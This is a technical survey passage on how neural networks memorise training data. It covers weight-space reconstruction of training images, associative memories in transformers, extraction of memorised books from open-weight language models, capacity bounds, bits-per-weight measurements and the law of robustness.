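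An ordinary network, by contrast, can memorise parity labels without learning the rule behind them. Abbe and Sandon drew images of a 13×13 grid in which each square was black with probability $\frac{1}{2}$, and labelled each image by whether the number of black squares was odd or even. They trained a standard network with three hidden layers of 128 units on 1,000 images, using random starting weights and ordinary SGD. The network learned to fit the training set but did no better than chance on test images. The training images almost certainly contained enough information to determine the rule, since elimination has only 169 unknowns to solve for, but the network's later layers had no mechanism for solving the equations.

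Gradient descent can, however, learn parities that involve only a few of the bits. *Wavelet-Based Parity Detection Revisited* (2025) summarises two results on these sparse parities. Daniely and Malach showed that gradient methods can train two-layer networks to learn them under specific input distributions, and Barak and colleagues found that SGD makes gradual, hidden progress on them before accuracy jumps. In these cases gradient descent finds the rule and stores it in the weights, which it never does in the memory-layer design.

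The two kinds of network also differ greatly in size. The memory layer uses $(m+1)(d+1)$ weights, roughly one for every bit of the training set. A CIFAR10 image has 3,072 pixel values of eight bits each, so storing all 50,000 images this way would take about 1.2 billion weights. The small Inception network that fitted random labels on the same images had 1.65 million weights. Fitting labels is a far smaller task than storing images, and the theory of memorisation capacity covers its limits. Goel and colleagues suggest shrinking the memory to what the learning algorithm needs, and using SGD for more than memorising. Engineers have also built memory modules into practical networks, but these don't usually use gradient steps to write one example per row.

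The step that fills the memory layer is still ordinary gradient descent. *Nested Learning* (2025) describes standard training similarly, treating backpropagation as an associative memory that links each input to the error in the network's prediction. An ordinary layer, though, has no empty rows for the scaled copies of the inputs, so they all go into the same weights.

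## How ordinarily trained networks retain individual examples

A linear model shows what happens when every scaled copy of a training input goes into the same weights. Its output is $w \cdot x$, the sum of each weight times the matching entry of the input. With the squared loss $\frac{1}{2}(w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2$, the error that scales each copy is $w_t \cdot x_i - y_i$. After any number of steps,

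$$w = w_0 + \sum_i c_i \, x_i$$

where $w_0$ is the starting weights. The coefficient $c_i$ is minus the step size times the sum of the errors on example $i$ at the steps that used it. Larger batches change the coefficients but not the form of the equation.

Suppose the training set contains $x_1 = (1,0,1)$ with label $1$ and $x_2 = (0,1,1)$ with label $-1$. SGD starts from zero, takes the two examples in turn, and uses a step size of $\frac{1}{2}$.

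| Step | Example | Error before the step | $c_1$ | $c_2$ | Weights after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x_1$ | −1 | 0.5 | 0 | (0.5, 0, 0.5) |
| 2 | $x_2$ | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.75 | (0.5, −0.75, −0.25) |
| 3 | $x_1$ | −0.75 | 0.875 | −0.75 | (0.875, −0.75, 0.125) |
| 4 | $x_2$ | 0.375 | 0.875 | −0.9375 | (0.875, −0.9375, −0.0625) |
| Limit | | 0 | 1 | −1 | (1, −1, 0) |

The first step fits $x_1$ exactly. Because the two inputs share their third entry, the second step lowers the prediction for $x_1$ from 1 to 0.25. From then on the error halves at each step, and the weights approach $x_1 - x_2$.

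Many other weights fit both examples, since adding any multiple of $(1,1,-1)$ to the solution changes neither prediction. That direction is perpendicular to both inputs, so SGD never moves along it. SGD therefore ends at the solution closest to where it started, which is the minimum-norm solution if the weights start at zero.

The final weights consist entirely of training inputs, but they don't determine what those inputs were. Training on $(1,0,0)$ with label $1$ and $(0,1,0)$ with label $-1$ would have given the same weights, $(1,-1,0)$.

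We also cannot tell from the form of the sum whether the model has learned the target function. If the weights start at zero, the prediction for a new input $x$ is $\sum_i c_i \, (x_i \cdot x)$, a weighted total of its similarities to the training inputs. The prediction has this form whether the model has found the correct linear rule or fitted noise. Any rule and any peculiarities of the sample are stored in the same three numbers.

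### ReLU networks trained past zero error

In a network with several layers, the gradient of the output depends on the current weights, so training adds up gradients taken at many weight settings. But if training continues long after the network has fitted every example, a simpler sum emerges, in which every gradient is taken at the final weights. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) and *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2020) proved this for two-class problems with labels $+1$ and $-1$.

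Their theorems require the loss to fall roughly exponentially with the margin $y_i f_w(x_i)$, as the logistic loss does. The network must also be homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all its weights by $c$ multiplies its output by $c^L$ for some fixed $L$. Networks of ReLU units, which output their total input if positive and zero otherwise, are homogeneous if they have no skip connections (links that bypass a layer) and no bias terms (constants added to a unit's input) after the first layer. For ReLU networks, the theorems also assume infinitesimally small gradient steps. Finally, the training loss must at some point fall low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly.

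Under these conditions the weights grow forever, because larger weights mean larger margins and the loss never quite reaches zero. Their direction is what matters for classification. Lyu and Li showed that any direction the weights keep approaching must satisfy the equation below, and Ji and Telgarsky showed that the weights do settle on a single direction. Rescaled so that the smallest margin is 1, the limiting weights $\tilde{w}$ satisfy

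$$\tilde{w} = \sum_i \lambda_i \, y_i \, \nabla_w f_{\tilde{w}}(x_i), \qquad \lambda_i \geq 0, \qquad \lambda_i = 0 \ \text{ unless } \ y_i f_{\tilde{w}}(x_i) = 1$$

These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for the problem of finding the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1.

The last condition means that only examples on the margin, those the network classifies least confidently, contribute to the sum. This is because the exponential loss scales each example's gradient by about $e^{-\text{margin}}$, a factor about 22,000 times as large for an example with a margin of 10 as for one with a margin of 20. The imbalance grows with the weights, and the contributions of the easier examples become negligible in comparison.

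Practical training only approximates this limit because the size of the weights grows extremely slowly, as $(\log t)^{1/L}$ with training time $t$. The conditions may be stricter than necessary, since Ji and Telgarsky found that margins also settled in a DenseNet, an image network with skip connections and biases.

### Recovering training images from the weights

In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022) took the weights as given and searched for inputs and coefficients that would satisfy the equation. This gives one equation per weight, and each image adds one unknown per pixel value plus its coefficient. For 500 CIFAR10 images and their network, there are about 1.5 million unknowns and 4.1 million equations.

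They trained fully connected networks with two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units. Some networks learned to tell animals from vehicles in 500 CIFAR10 images, and others learned to tell odd from even digits in 500 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The first layer's weights started very small, and training ran for a million steps, each using the full training set. The networks fitted every training image and correctly classified 77.6 percent of new CIFAR10 images and 88.0 percent of new digits, where guessing would give 50 percent.

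The search began with 1,000 images of random noise, twice as many as in the training set. Gradient descent adjusted their pixels and coefficients to reduce the mismatch between the two sides of the equation, with penalties for negative coefficients and impossible pixel values. After 100 searches with different settings, dozens of candidates were slightly noisy copies of particular training images. Good copies came from images on the margin, as the theory predicts. When Haim and colleagues displayed the first-layer weights of each unit as a picture, at most three or four resembled a training image, so most of the recoverable images were spread across many weights.

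These networks had learned usable rules and had also retained the appearance of individual pictures. Memorisation scores cannot detect that retention. However, Haim and colleagues identified the successful copies by comparing all the candidates with the real training set, which an attacker could not do. Their experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the weights contain the images than that an attacker could extract them.

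Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues (2023) relaxed some of the conditions in *Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks*. They handled more than two classes, used ordinary weight decay instead of small starting weights, and recovered images from networks trained on 5,000 examples, five times the previous maximum. They left convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, to future research.

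Very wide networks can come closer to the linear case. With suitable starting weights, they behave almost as linear functions of their weights, so the total change during training is a weighted sum of gradients at the starting weights, which can include every example, whether or not it lies on the margin. *Data Reconstruction* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Loo and colleagues that someone who has both the starting and the final weights can then recover the whole training set. The proof assumes infinite width, but *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) reports that recovery of 100 training examples improves steadily as a finite network gets wider. For kernel methods, which predict by weighted similarity to the training examples, *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data* (2025) reconstructs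 the data using only the model's answers to queries, without its weights.

### When the weights do not determine the data

Having more equations than unknowns doesn't guarantee a unique solution. Shen and colleagues worked out what the KKT equation determines in two-layer networks whose units raise their total input to a fixed power $\alpha$:

- For $\alpha = 1$, a linear network, it determines only the weighted sum $\sum_i \lambda_i y_i x_i$, as in the example with three weights.
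- For $\alpha = 2$, it determines only a weighted sum of the products of pairs of input entries. Many different sets of inputs produce the same sum.
- For $\alpha \geq 3$, it determines a sum of products of three or more entries, which can almost always be broken down into individual examples in only one way.

The positive result requires linearly independent inputs of equal length. With $\alpha = 3$ and $d$ input entries, the network also needs at least $d(d+1)/2$ units, or 4.7 million for CIFAR10 images. Haim and colleagues' networks had 1,000 units per layer and used ReLU, which is not a polynomial, so the theorem doesn't explain their success.

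ReLU networks share some of the ambiguity of linear ones. Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) point out in *No Prior, No Leakage* that if two inputs with the same label activate the same units, replacing them with a single input somewhere between them satisfies the equation equally well. One input can also be split into two that lie on either side of it. If the training inputs leave some direction of the input space unused, the two halves can move apart along that direction without limit. The first-layer weights are sums of training inputs, so they have no component in the unused direction, and moving the halves along it does not change any unit's activation. Five hundred CIFAR10 images always leave such a direction because they cannot span the 3,072 dimensions of the input space. However, the theorem covers only two-layer networks, and Haim and colleagues used three layers.

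To recover the real data, an attacker therefore needs to know something about it in advance. Refael and colleagues trained a network on 500 random points at distance 1 from the origin and started the search at various distances. Every search satisfied the equation about equally well, but those that started further out ended further from the true points. The researchers also shifted all the pixel values of CIFAR10 images by a constant that the search did not take into account. After a shift of 0.5 the reconstructions were vague, often resembling averages of several images, and after a shift of 5 they failed entirely.

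Refael and colleagues conclude that longer training makes a network safer, because the number of alternatives grows as the equation holds more exactly. But Haim and colleagues had found that longer training improved reconstruction. Both findings can hold if prior knowledge makes the difference, since Haim and colleagues' search used the range of valid pixel values, which could rule out distant alternatives. Hiding that range would not be a dependable defence, because an attacker might be able to infer it from the model, as Refael and colleagues acknowledge.

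### Storing pairs in one matrix

A network can also retain an example without holding a recoverable copy, so long as the right input brings back the right output. A matrix of weights can do this for many pairs at once, as an associative memory. To link keys $k_i$ to values $v_i$, both vectors, add up their outer products, the tables formed by multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other:

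$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top$$

Gradient descent naturally produces matrices of this kind, because the gradient for a layer's weights on one example is the outer product of an error signal and the layer's input. If the keys have length 1, multiplying $W$ by a stored key returns

$$W k_j = v_j + \sum_{i \neq j} (k_i \cdot k_j) \, v_i$$

The first term is the correct value, and the rest is interference from keys that overlap with $k_j$.

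For example, let the keys $(1,0)$, $(0.6,0.8)$ and $(0,1)$ stand for three questions, with their answers A, B and C represented by perpendicular vectors. The second key overlaps with the first by 0.6 and with the third by 0.8, so querying the memory with it gives scores of 0.6 for A, 1 for B and 0.8 for C. Picking the highest score still yields the correct answer, B. But if the first and third questions both had the answer A, their overlaps would add up to a score of 1.4 for A, and the memory would wrongly return A.

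*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) gives a calculation of how much such a matrix can hold. If keys and values are random vectors of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, each of the $N$ stored pairs typically contributes about $1/d$ to a wrong answer's score, with a random sign. These contributions partly cancel, leaving a total of about $\sqrt{N}/d$, compared with about 1 for the correct answer. Recall therefore works until $N$ approaches $d^2$, the number of weights, apart from logarithmic factors. Perpendicular keys would avoid interference, but only $d$ of them fit in $d$ dimensions. The result requires every key to have a different answer, for the reason the example shows. A single gradient step from zero, on a loss that rewards overlap with the correct answer, produces this matrix.

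Nichani and colleagues then studied transformers, the networks behind most language models. Transformers combine attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, with small fully connected networks called MLPs. In the test, each prompt contains a subject and a relation, such as "France" and "capital", among irrelevant tokens, and the model must supply the answer. They proved that a one-layer transformer can answer every question correctly if the number of weights in either its attention or its MLP is proportional to the number of facts, again ignoring logarithmic factors.

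In experiments, the number of facts that trained models could recall with at least 99 percent accuracy grew in proportion to their total number of weights. Within limits, attention weights could also substitute for MLP weights. The task therefore doesn't determine which part of the network will hold a fact, which makes it harder to predict where memorised content is. Nichani and colleagues leave open to what extent larger models rely on similar memories.

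### From single examples to shared features

Whether a network represents individual examples or the features they share can depend on how much training data it has. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with a toy model that compresses 10,000 input numbers into two hidden numbers and then tries to reconstruct the input. Each input number, called a feature, is zero 99.9 percent of the time.

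When the training set was small, the hidden vectors of the training examples formed a regular polygon with one corner per example, so each example had its own direction even though there were far more examples than dimensions. With thousands of examples, the model represented five of the features as directions arranged in a pentagon and barely represented the others. At sizes in between, the arrangement was messy and the error on new data peaked.

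Adam Jermyn replicated the pattern, but the transition came at different training-set sizes. His models with two hidden dimensions began to represent features once each had appeared about ten times in the training set, however strong the weight decay was. Jermyn also repeated one example five times in a training set of 30,000. The model represented that example with its own direction, alongside four features instead of five, so memorised and general content competed for the same two dimensions. Henighan and colleagues call their account naive and do not claim that it extends to real models.

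### Memorised books in language models

The reconstruction equation does not apply directly to language models, which have skip connections and normally stop training far short of zero loss. Evidence of what they retain comes mainly from their output. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured how much of 200 books could be extracted from 14 open-weight models. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that several of the models were trained on. The researchers drew half of the 200 at random and chose the rest, including popular titles and books by authors suing Meta.

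They slid a window of 100 tokens through each book, ten characters at a time. At each position, they prompted the model with the first 50 tokens and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50, which is the product of the individual token probabilities. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1 percent, which requires an average of about 87 percent per token. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall within at least one extracted continuation.

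Llama models were tested on books published after their training to check that a good model couldn't reach this threshold by guessing. In one of these books, no continuation had a probability as high as $10^{-13}$ percent, except in the copyright notice and popular quotations. The threshold is therefore conservative, and the measured coverage is a lower bound on what the models have memorised.

Memorisation varied widely between books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6 percent of randomly chosen Books3 passages, and most of the 200 books had coverage below 2 percent. But its coverage of the first Harry Potter book was 96.3 percent, and it had memorised essentially all of George Orwell's *1984*. The table compares Harry Potter with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta, at stricter thresholds. All three models had Books3 in their training data.

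| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% probability | At 10% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Harry Potter | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | Harry Potter | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | Harry Potter | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

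A model does not necessarily memorise a book that is in its training data. Larger models generally memorised more, as Carlini and colleagues had found, and newer versions of Llama memorised more than older ones of similar size. Extra copies of the text elsewhere in the training data probably matter too. Phi 4 could reproduce famous quotations that appear in one copyrighted book, even though Microsoft did not train it on whole copyrighted books.

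Coverage also depends on the prompt. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, lengthening the prompt from 50 to 800 tokens raised Llama 3.1 70B's coverage from about 12.5 percent to nearly 80 percent. The weights were the same in both tests, so the short prompts had missed much of what the model had memorised.

Tests on short extracts supply 50 tokens of the real text each time, so they do not show that a model can reproduce a book from end to end. Cooper and colleagues therefore gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of Harry Potter and had it continue from its own output, using a deterministic search for the most probable text. The model tended to stop at the ends of chapters, so their program inserted the next chapter heading whenever it did. This produced a nearly exact copy of the whole 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. They describe the book as an extreme case, unlike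 most of the others they tested.

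## How many examples a network can memorise

A network can hold whole books, but its weights are limited in number and precision, so there is a limit to what they can store. This limit is the network's memorisation capacity, measured as the largest number of arbitrarily labelled examples, or of bits, that it can hold. Counting gives an upper bound. If a network has $W$ weights of $B$ bits each, there are at most $2^{WB}$ ways to set them, and so at most $2^{WB}$ functions it can compute. There are $2^N$ ways to give each of $N$ examples one of two labels. The network can fit all of these labellings only if

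$$WB \geq N$$

If the weights hold ten bits too few, the network can fit at most one in 1,024 of the possible labellings. With $C$ possible labels, the requirement rises to $N \log_2 C$ bits. The weights don't need to store the inputs, because whoever asks for a label supplies the input.

In the random-label experiment on CIFAR10, the small Inception network needed to store only a tenth of a bit per weight, far below this limit.

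### A single linear unit

A linear unit outputs $+1$ if $w \cdot x$ is positive and $-1$ if it is negative. With two weights, the boundary is a line through the origin. If we turn this line through a full circle, it crosses each training point twice, and each crossing changes one label. The unit can therefore produce $2N$ labellings of $N$ points, provided no two points lie on the same line through the origin. That covers all 4 labellings of two points, 6 of the 8 labellings of three points, and 8 of the 16 labellings of four.

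The share of labellings of $N$ points that the unit can produce with $d$ weights equals the probability of getting fewer than $d$ heads in $N-1$ tosses of a fair coin. This share is one half when $N = 2d$, and for large $d$ it drops steeply as $N$ passes $2d$. A unit with 1,000 weights can fit about 99 percent of the labellings of 1,900 points, but only about 1.5 percent of the labellings of 2,100.

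The capacity of a linear unit is therefore two random labels, or two bits, per weight. Morris and colleagues trace this figure to work by Thomas Cover in 1965 and Elizabeth Gardner in 1988. More precise weights would not raise it, because the coin-toss formula already allows unlimited precision.

### How few weights can suffice

Networks with several layers are harder to analyse, so theorists usually construct weights that fit any given labels and count how many they used. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers*, proved that a ReLU network with two hidden layers can fit any $N$ distinct inputs if the widths of the two layers multiply to about $4N$. The labels can be any numbers between $-1$ and $1$. For inputs with $d$ entries, the total number of weights is

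$$4N + (2d+6)\sqrt{N} + 1$$

Yun and colleagues' construction needs about 1.6 million weights to memorise 50,000 CIFAR10 images, and most of these weights connect pixels to the first hidden layer. An earlier construction that used one hidden unit per example would need about 154 million. Yun and colleagues chose weights that give every example its own pattern of active units, even though many examples share each unit.

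*On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) shows that a network can memorise $N$ training examples with only about $\sqrt{N}$ weights, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. The network is 12 units wide and about $\sqrt{N}$ layers deep. Its first layers reduce each input to a position on a line, which is divided into about $\sqrt{N}$ intervals. For each interval, the weights contain two very long numbers, one made by joining the positions of the training examples in that interval end to end, and the other by joining their labels.

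Suppose an interval contains examples at positions 17, 42 and 58, with labels 3, 1 and 4. The digits of a few weights store these as a lookup table of two numbers, which in decimal would be 174258 for the positions and 314 for the labels. For an input at position 42, the later layers read the first number two digits at a time until they find 42, then read the corresponding digit of the second number, which is 1.

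This doesn't contradict the counting bound, because each of these weights needs about $\sqrt{N}$ bits, or about $N$ bits in total. Vardi and colleagues showed that $N^{1-\epsilon}$ weights suffice if each has about $N^{\epsilon}$ bits, for any $\epsilon$ from 0 to $\frac{1}{2}$. A million examples could therefore be memorised with either a million weights of a few bits or a thousand weights of about a thousand bits. Real networks typically use 16 or 32 bits per weight, which leaves little room to reduce the number of weights this way. Even with unlimited precision, the number could not fall much below $\sqrt{N}$, because a ReLU network with $W$ weights cannot fit every labelling of a set much larger than $W^2$.

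Yun and colleagues assume only that the inputs are distinct, whereas Vardi and colleagues assume a minimum distance between them. Eduardo Sontag proved that, without a minimum distance, a network needs at least $(N-1)/2$ weights in the worst case. Distance matters because the closer two examples are, the more digits the lookup table needs to tell their positions apart.

*Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (2026) works out how the distance between examples affects how much depth adds to capacity. Capacity grows roughly as width squared times depth squared if the examples are reasonably far apart, but only as width squared times depth, which is roughly the number of weights, if some are exponentially close together.

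Kajitsuka and Sato (2024) proved in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* that a transformer can assign one label to each of $N$ token sequences with about $\sqrt{N}$ weights, and that fewer are not enough. The length of the sequences hardly affects this number, because the same weights process every token. A single attention layer averages the tokens' codes into a number that identifies the sequence, and fully connected layers then look up its label. As before, the tokens must be a minimum distance apart and each weight needs about $\sqrt{N}$ bits.

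Language models have a harder task, because the same context can precede different tokens and the model has to match the whole distribution of next tokens. *Next-token prediction capacity* (2024) therefore measures capacity by the number of distinct contexts rather than documents. A one-layer transformer needs a number of weights proportional to the number of contexts times the vocabulary size.

*Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* (2025) proves that some sets of $N$ sequences require about $N$ weights to memorise, and that letting the model write out intermediate steps before answering doesn't effectively reduce this number. A counting argument implies a linear requirement like this whenever the weights have fixed precision.

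### What SGD can find

The theorems so far show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. Vardi and colleagues leave open whether gradient descent can memorise $N$ examples with far fewer than $N$ weights. Yun and colleagues proved that SGD quickly reaches a much lower loss if it starts close enough to weights that fit every example, but they did not show how SGD would get that close.

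Daniely (2019), in *Neural Networks Learning and Memorization with (almost) no Over-Parameterization*, proved that SGD from random starting weights trains a network with one hidden layer to memorise all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of $m$ points. The points are drawn uniformly from the surface of a sphere and labelled $+1$ or $-1$ at random. The network uses a number of weights proportional to $m$, apart from logarithmic factors, and training takes about $m/\epsilon^2$ steps. If $\epsilon$ is smaller than $1/m$, the network memorises every point, which takes about $m^3$ steps but no more weights. The best previous results had needed about $m^2$ weights.

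The proof relies on specially chosen starting weights. The hidden units come in pairs with identical incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights, so the network initially outputs zero for every input. The outgoing weights are also very large, so tiny changes to the incoming weights are enough to fit the labels. Over such small changes, the network's output changes almost linearly with the incoming weights, as it does in very wide networks. Daniely's main contribution was to show how few hidden units this approximation needs.

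The assumptions about the data matter as much as those about the network. The theorem assumes random points on a high-dimensional sphere, which are nearly perpendicular to each other and so barely interfere. Photographs of cats overlap far more. The theorem also requires more points than dimensions, with $m$ growing as a fixed power of $d$. Daniely leaves standard starting weights and deeper networks as open questions.

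| Theorem | Network | Condition on the inputs | Weights for $N$ examples | Does SGD find them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | ReLU, two hidden layers | Distinct | About $4N$, plus connections to the input | If it starts near a solution |
| Vardi and colleagues | ReLU, very deep and narrow | A minimum distance apart | About $\sqrt{N}$ | Open question |
| Kajitsuka and Sato | Transformer, one attention layer | Tokens a minimum distance apart | About $\sqrt{N}$ | Not covered by the theorem |
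| Daniely | One hidden layer | Random points on a sphere | About $N$ | Yes, from special starting weights |

### Bits per weight in language models

Experiments can measure how much of this capacity training uses. Morris and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of 64 tokens, with each token chosen at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. The tokens are random, so there is no rule to learn, and each sequence contains 704 bits, or 11 per token. The number of bits memorised is the total in the dataset minus the number needed to encode the dataset using the trained model's predictions.

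The models had between 100,000 and 20 million weights and trained for a million steps. As the dataset grew, the number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off at a value roughly proportional to the number of weights. A model with 6.86 million weights held about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 complete sequences. Models trained with 16-bit numbers held an average of 3.51 bits per weight. Doubling the precision to 32 bits raised the average only to 3.83, so most of the additional bits stored no data. These figures are lower bounds, since better training might have found weights that hold more.

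Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual knowledge language models can store. They generated biographies of imaginary people in varied English sentences, with random birth dates, birthplaces, universities, subjects of study and employers. Each person's details amount to about 48 bits, plus a few for the name. Models that had seen each fact 1,000 times held about 2 bits per weight, regardless of their size or shape. At that rate, a model with 100 million weights could hold the details of nearly four million people. They estimated that a model with 7 billion weights could hold more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

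Several conditions reduced capacity:

- With 100 exposures per fact, it fell to 1 bit per weight.
- Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits did no harm, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per weight.
- When seven eighths of the training text was junk, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures. Marking the useful text with a special token reduced the loss to a factor of 2.

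In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could recall every fact in a set of random triples, such as (Paris, capital_of, France), with a separate token for each entity. They tuned the training settings thoroughly and allowed up to 40,000 exposures. The necessary width grew only as the logarithm of the number of facts, which ranged from 45 to 49,920.

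That figure leaves out the embedding table, which stores a learned vector for each entity, so it seems far better than one weight for every few bits. For the largest dataset, the table held 99 percent of the weights, and the rest of the network had only 4,617. When Basareh and colleagues counted every weight, capacity levelled off at 2.04 to 2.19 bits per weight.

| Study | Material | What counts as stored | Bits per weight |
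|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random token sequences | Every bit of improvement in prediction | 3.51 (16-bit), 3.83 (32-bit) |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts in English biographies | Information in the facts alone | 2 (1,000 exposures), 1 (100 exposures) |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random triples | Datasets that the model recalls completely | 2.04 to 2.19 |

Longer training probably does not explain the gap between 2 and 3.5 bits, since Basareh and colleagues allowed 40 times as many exposures as Allen-Zhu and Li and got almost the same result. The gap more likely comes from differences in how the studies counted. Allen-Zhu and Li's models had to handle English sentences as well as facts, but only the facts counted. Basareh and colleagues counted only datasets that a model recalled perfectly. Morris and colleagues took the highest total for any dataset, including those too large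 to memorise completely. The studies differ in too many other ways for this explanation to be certain.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) takes 2 to 4 bits per weight as the plausible range and uses models' factual knowledge to estimate the sizes of models whose developers don't disclose them.

### When the data exceed capacity

Basareh and colleagues also trained models on relations that hold in both directions, such as being someone's sibling, where half of the facts follow from the other half. From 360 facts upwards, the models needed less width for these facts than for random ones, but only after thorough tuning. When the researchers tuned just the learning rate and batch size, the structured facts took as much width as random ones. How much capacity the same facts use can therefore depend on whether the model learns the rule that links them.

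To measure this division in ordinary text, Morris and colleagues used their comparison with a reference model to split what a trained model holds into unintended memorisation, which is specific to the training set, and generalisation. Suppose a text takes 700 bits to write out without a model, 200 bits with a reference model, and 150 bits with the trained model. The trained model saves 550 bits in total. The 50 bits that it saves beyond the reference model are unintended memorisation, and the other 500 are generalisation. In general, unintended memorisation of a text $x$ is

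$$\max\left(0, \; \log_2 \frac{p_{\text{trained}}(x)}{p_{\text{reference}}(x)}\right)$$

They trained models on deduplicated web text, using a larger model trained on much more text as the reference. While the dataset fit within a model's capacity, adding data increased unintended memorisation and did not improve predictions on new text. Once the data exceeded capacity, at around 100,000 sequences depending on the model, unintended memorisation fell and predictions on new text began to improve. The error on new text peaked near this point, a pattern known as double descent.

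Morris and colleagues suggest that when a model can no longer store each text separately, it has to share information between texts, and that this produces general rules. They call the onset of improvement "grokking", although others usually reserve that word for a sudden improvement late in training. The timing fits their explanation but doesn't prove it. The measure may also account for part of the fall in unintended memorisation, because it scores a text as zero whenever the reference model predicts it better than the trained model does, even if the trained model has retained some of the text's details.

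Large language models train on far more data than they can store. Llama 3 8B has 8 billion weights and trained on 15 trillion tokens, so at 3.6 bits per weight it can store about one bit per 500 tokens. Morris and colleagues fitted a formula for how well an observer can tell from a model's loss whether a text was in its training set. They tested it on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, using dataset sizes chosen to give scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. The actual scores were 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96. For models trained on at least 100 tokens per weight, the formula predicts that the observer will do no better than chance on an average text.

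Limited capacity is compatible with Llama 3.1 70B having memorised almost the whole of the first Harry Potter book. Capacity limits how much a model can retain about the average text, but the model can retain hundreds of times as much about a few texts that appear often in its training data.

### The cost of fitting noise smoothly

The capacity theorems require only that the network give the right output at each training input. Its output may change abruptly a short distance away, so an imperceptible change to a photograph could change the label the network gives it. The network's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of a change in output to the change in input that causes it. Fitting the labels while keeping this constant small can take many more weights than fitting the labels alone.

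Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider labels with noise of average variance $\sigma^2$ and a function $f$ whose mean squared training error is at most $\sigma^2 - \epsilon$. This is memorisation in the sense of training error below the best achievable. Apart from constant and logarithmic factors, they proved that

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \; \geq \; \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma} \sqrt{\frac{Nd}{W}}$$

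for $N$ examples with $d$ input entries and a network with $W$ weights. If the number of weights is close to the number of examples, the Lipschitz constant must be around $\sqrt{d}$. Reducing it to a fixed size that doesn't grow with $d$ requires about $Nd$ weights, which is $d$ times as many.

The theorem makes three assumptions. The labels must contain noise, because otherwise a small network might compute a smooth target function exactly. The weights must not be enormous, and small changes to them must produce small changes in the output. Finally, the inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that any function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on almost all of them. Points on a high-dimensional sphere and Gaussian data both have this property, and the theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions.

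The proof starts with a single function with Lipschitz constant $L$ and random labels of $+1$ and $-1$. By isoperimetry, the function can't be close to $+1$ on a sizeable share of inputs and close to $-1$ on another. The probability that it matches all $N$ labels is therefore at most about $e^{-Nd/L^2}$. A network with $W$ weights can compute roughly $e^{W}$ noticeably different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. The probability that any of them fits is at most about

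$$e^{W - Nd/L^2}$$

which is tiny unless $W$ is at least about $Nd/L^2$.

A network can achieve this bound by placing a smooth bump of the right height at each training input. This takes $N(d+1)$ weights, one for each number in the training inputs and labels. A network therefore needs roughly that many weights to fit noise smoothly, as in the memory layer of Goel and colleagues.

Bubeck and Sellke compared their prediction with experiments on MNIST, which has 60,000 images. They assumed that the images vary in only 15 to 150 effective dimensions, far fewer than their 784 pixels, and predicted that robust networks need 1 to 10 million weights. In the experiments, accuracy on slightly altered images jumped at about 200,000 weights and was still improving at 3 million. For ImageNet, they predicted at least 10 to 100 billion weights, more than any robustly trained network had at the time. They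 called these comparisons highly speculative because nobody knows the effective dimension or the right value for the noise.

*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removes the isoperimetry assumption, but its bound for general bounded inputs loses the factor $d$. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, replaces isoperimetry with a weaker condition that allows more extreme inputs. The original bound then holds as long as the number of weights, multiplied by a logarithmic factor, is at most about 61 times the number of examples. For larger networks, Peter's bound is weaker and implies only that a smooth fit needs about $N\sqrt{d}$ weights. Peter also reports that in July 2026 Shmalo proved a version for networks with one hidden layer that doesn't limit the size of the weights, but loses one logarithmic factor.

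The requirement applies only to networks that fit the noise. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training when the error reaches the noise level can avoid the requirement. A network may be able to learn a smooth target function with far fewer weights than it would need to memorise the noisy labels smoothly.

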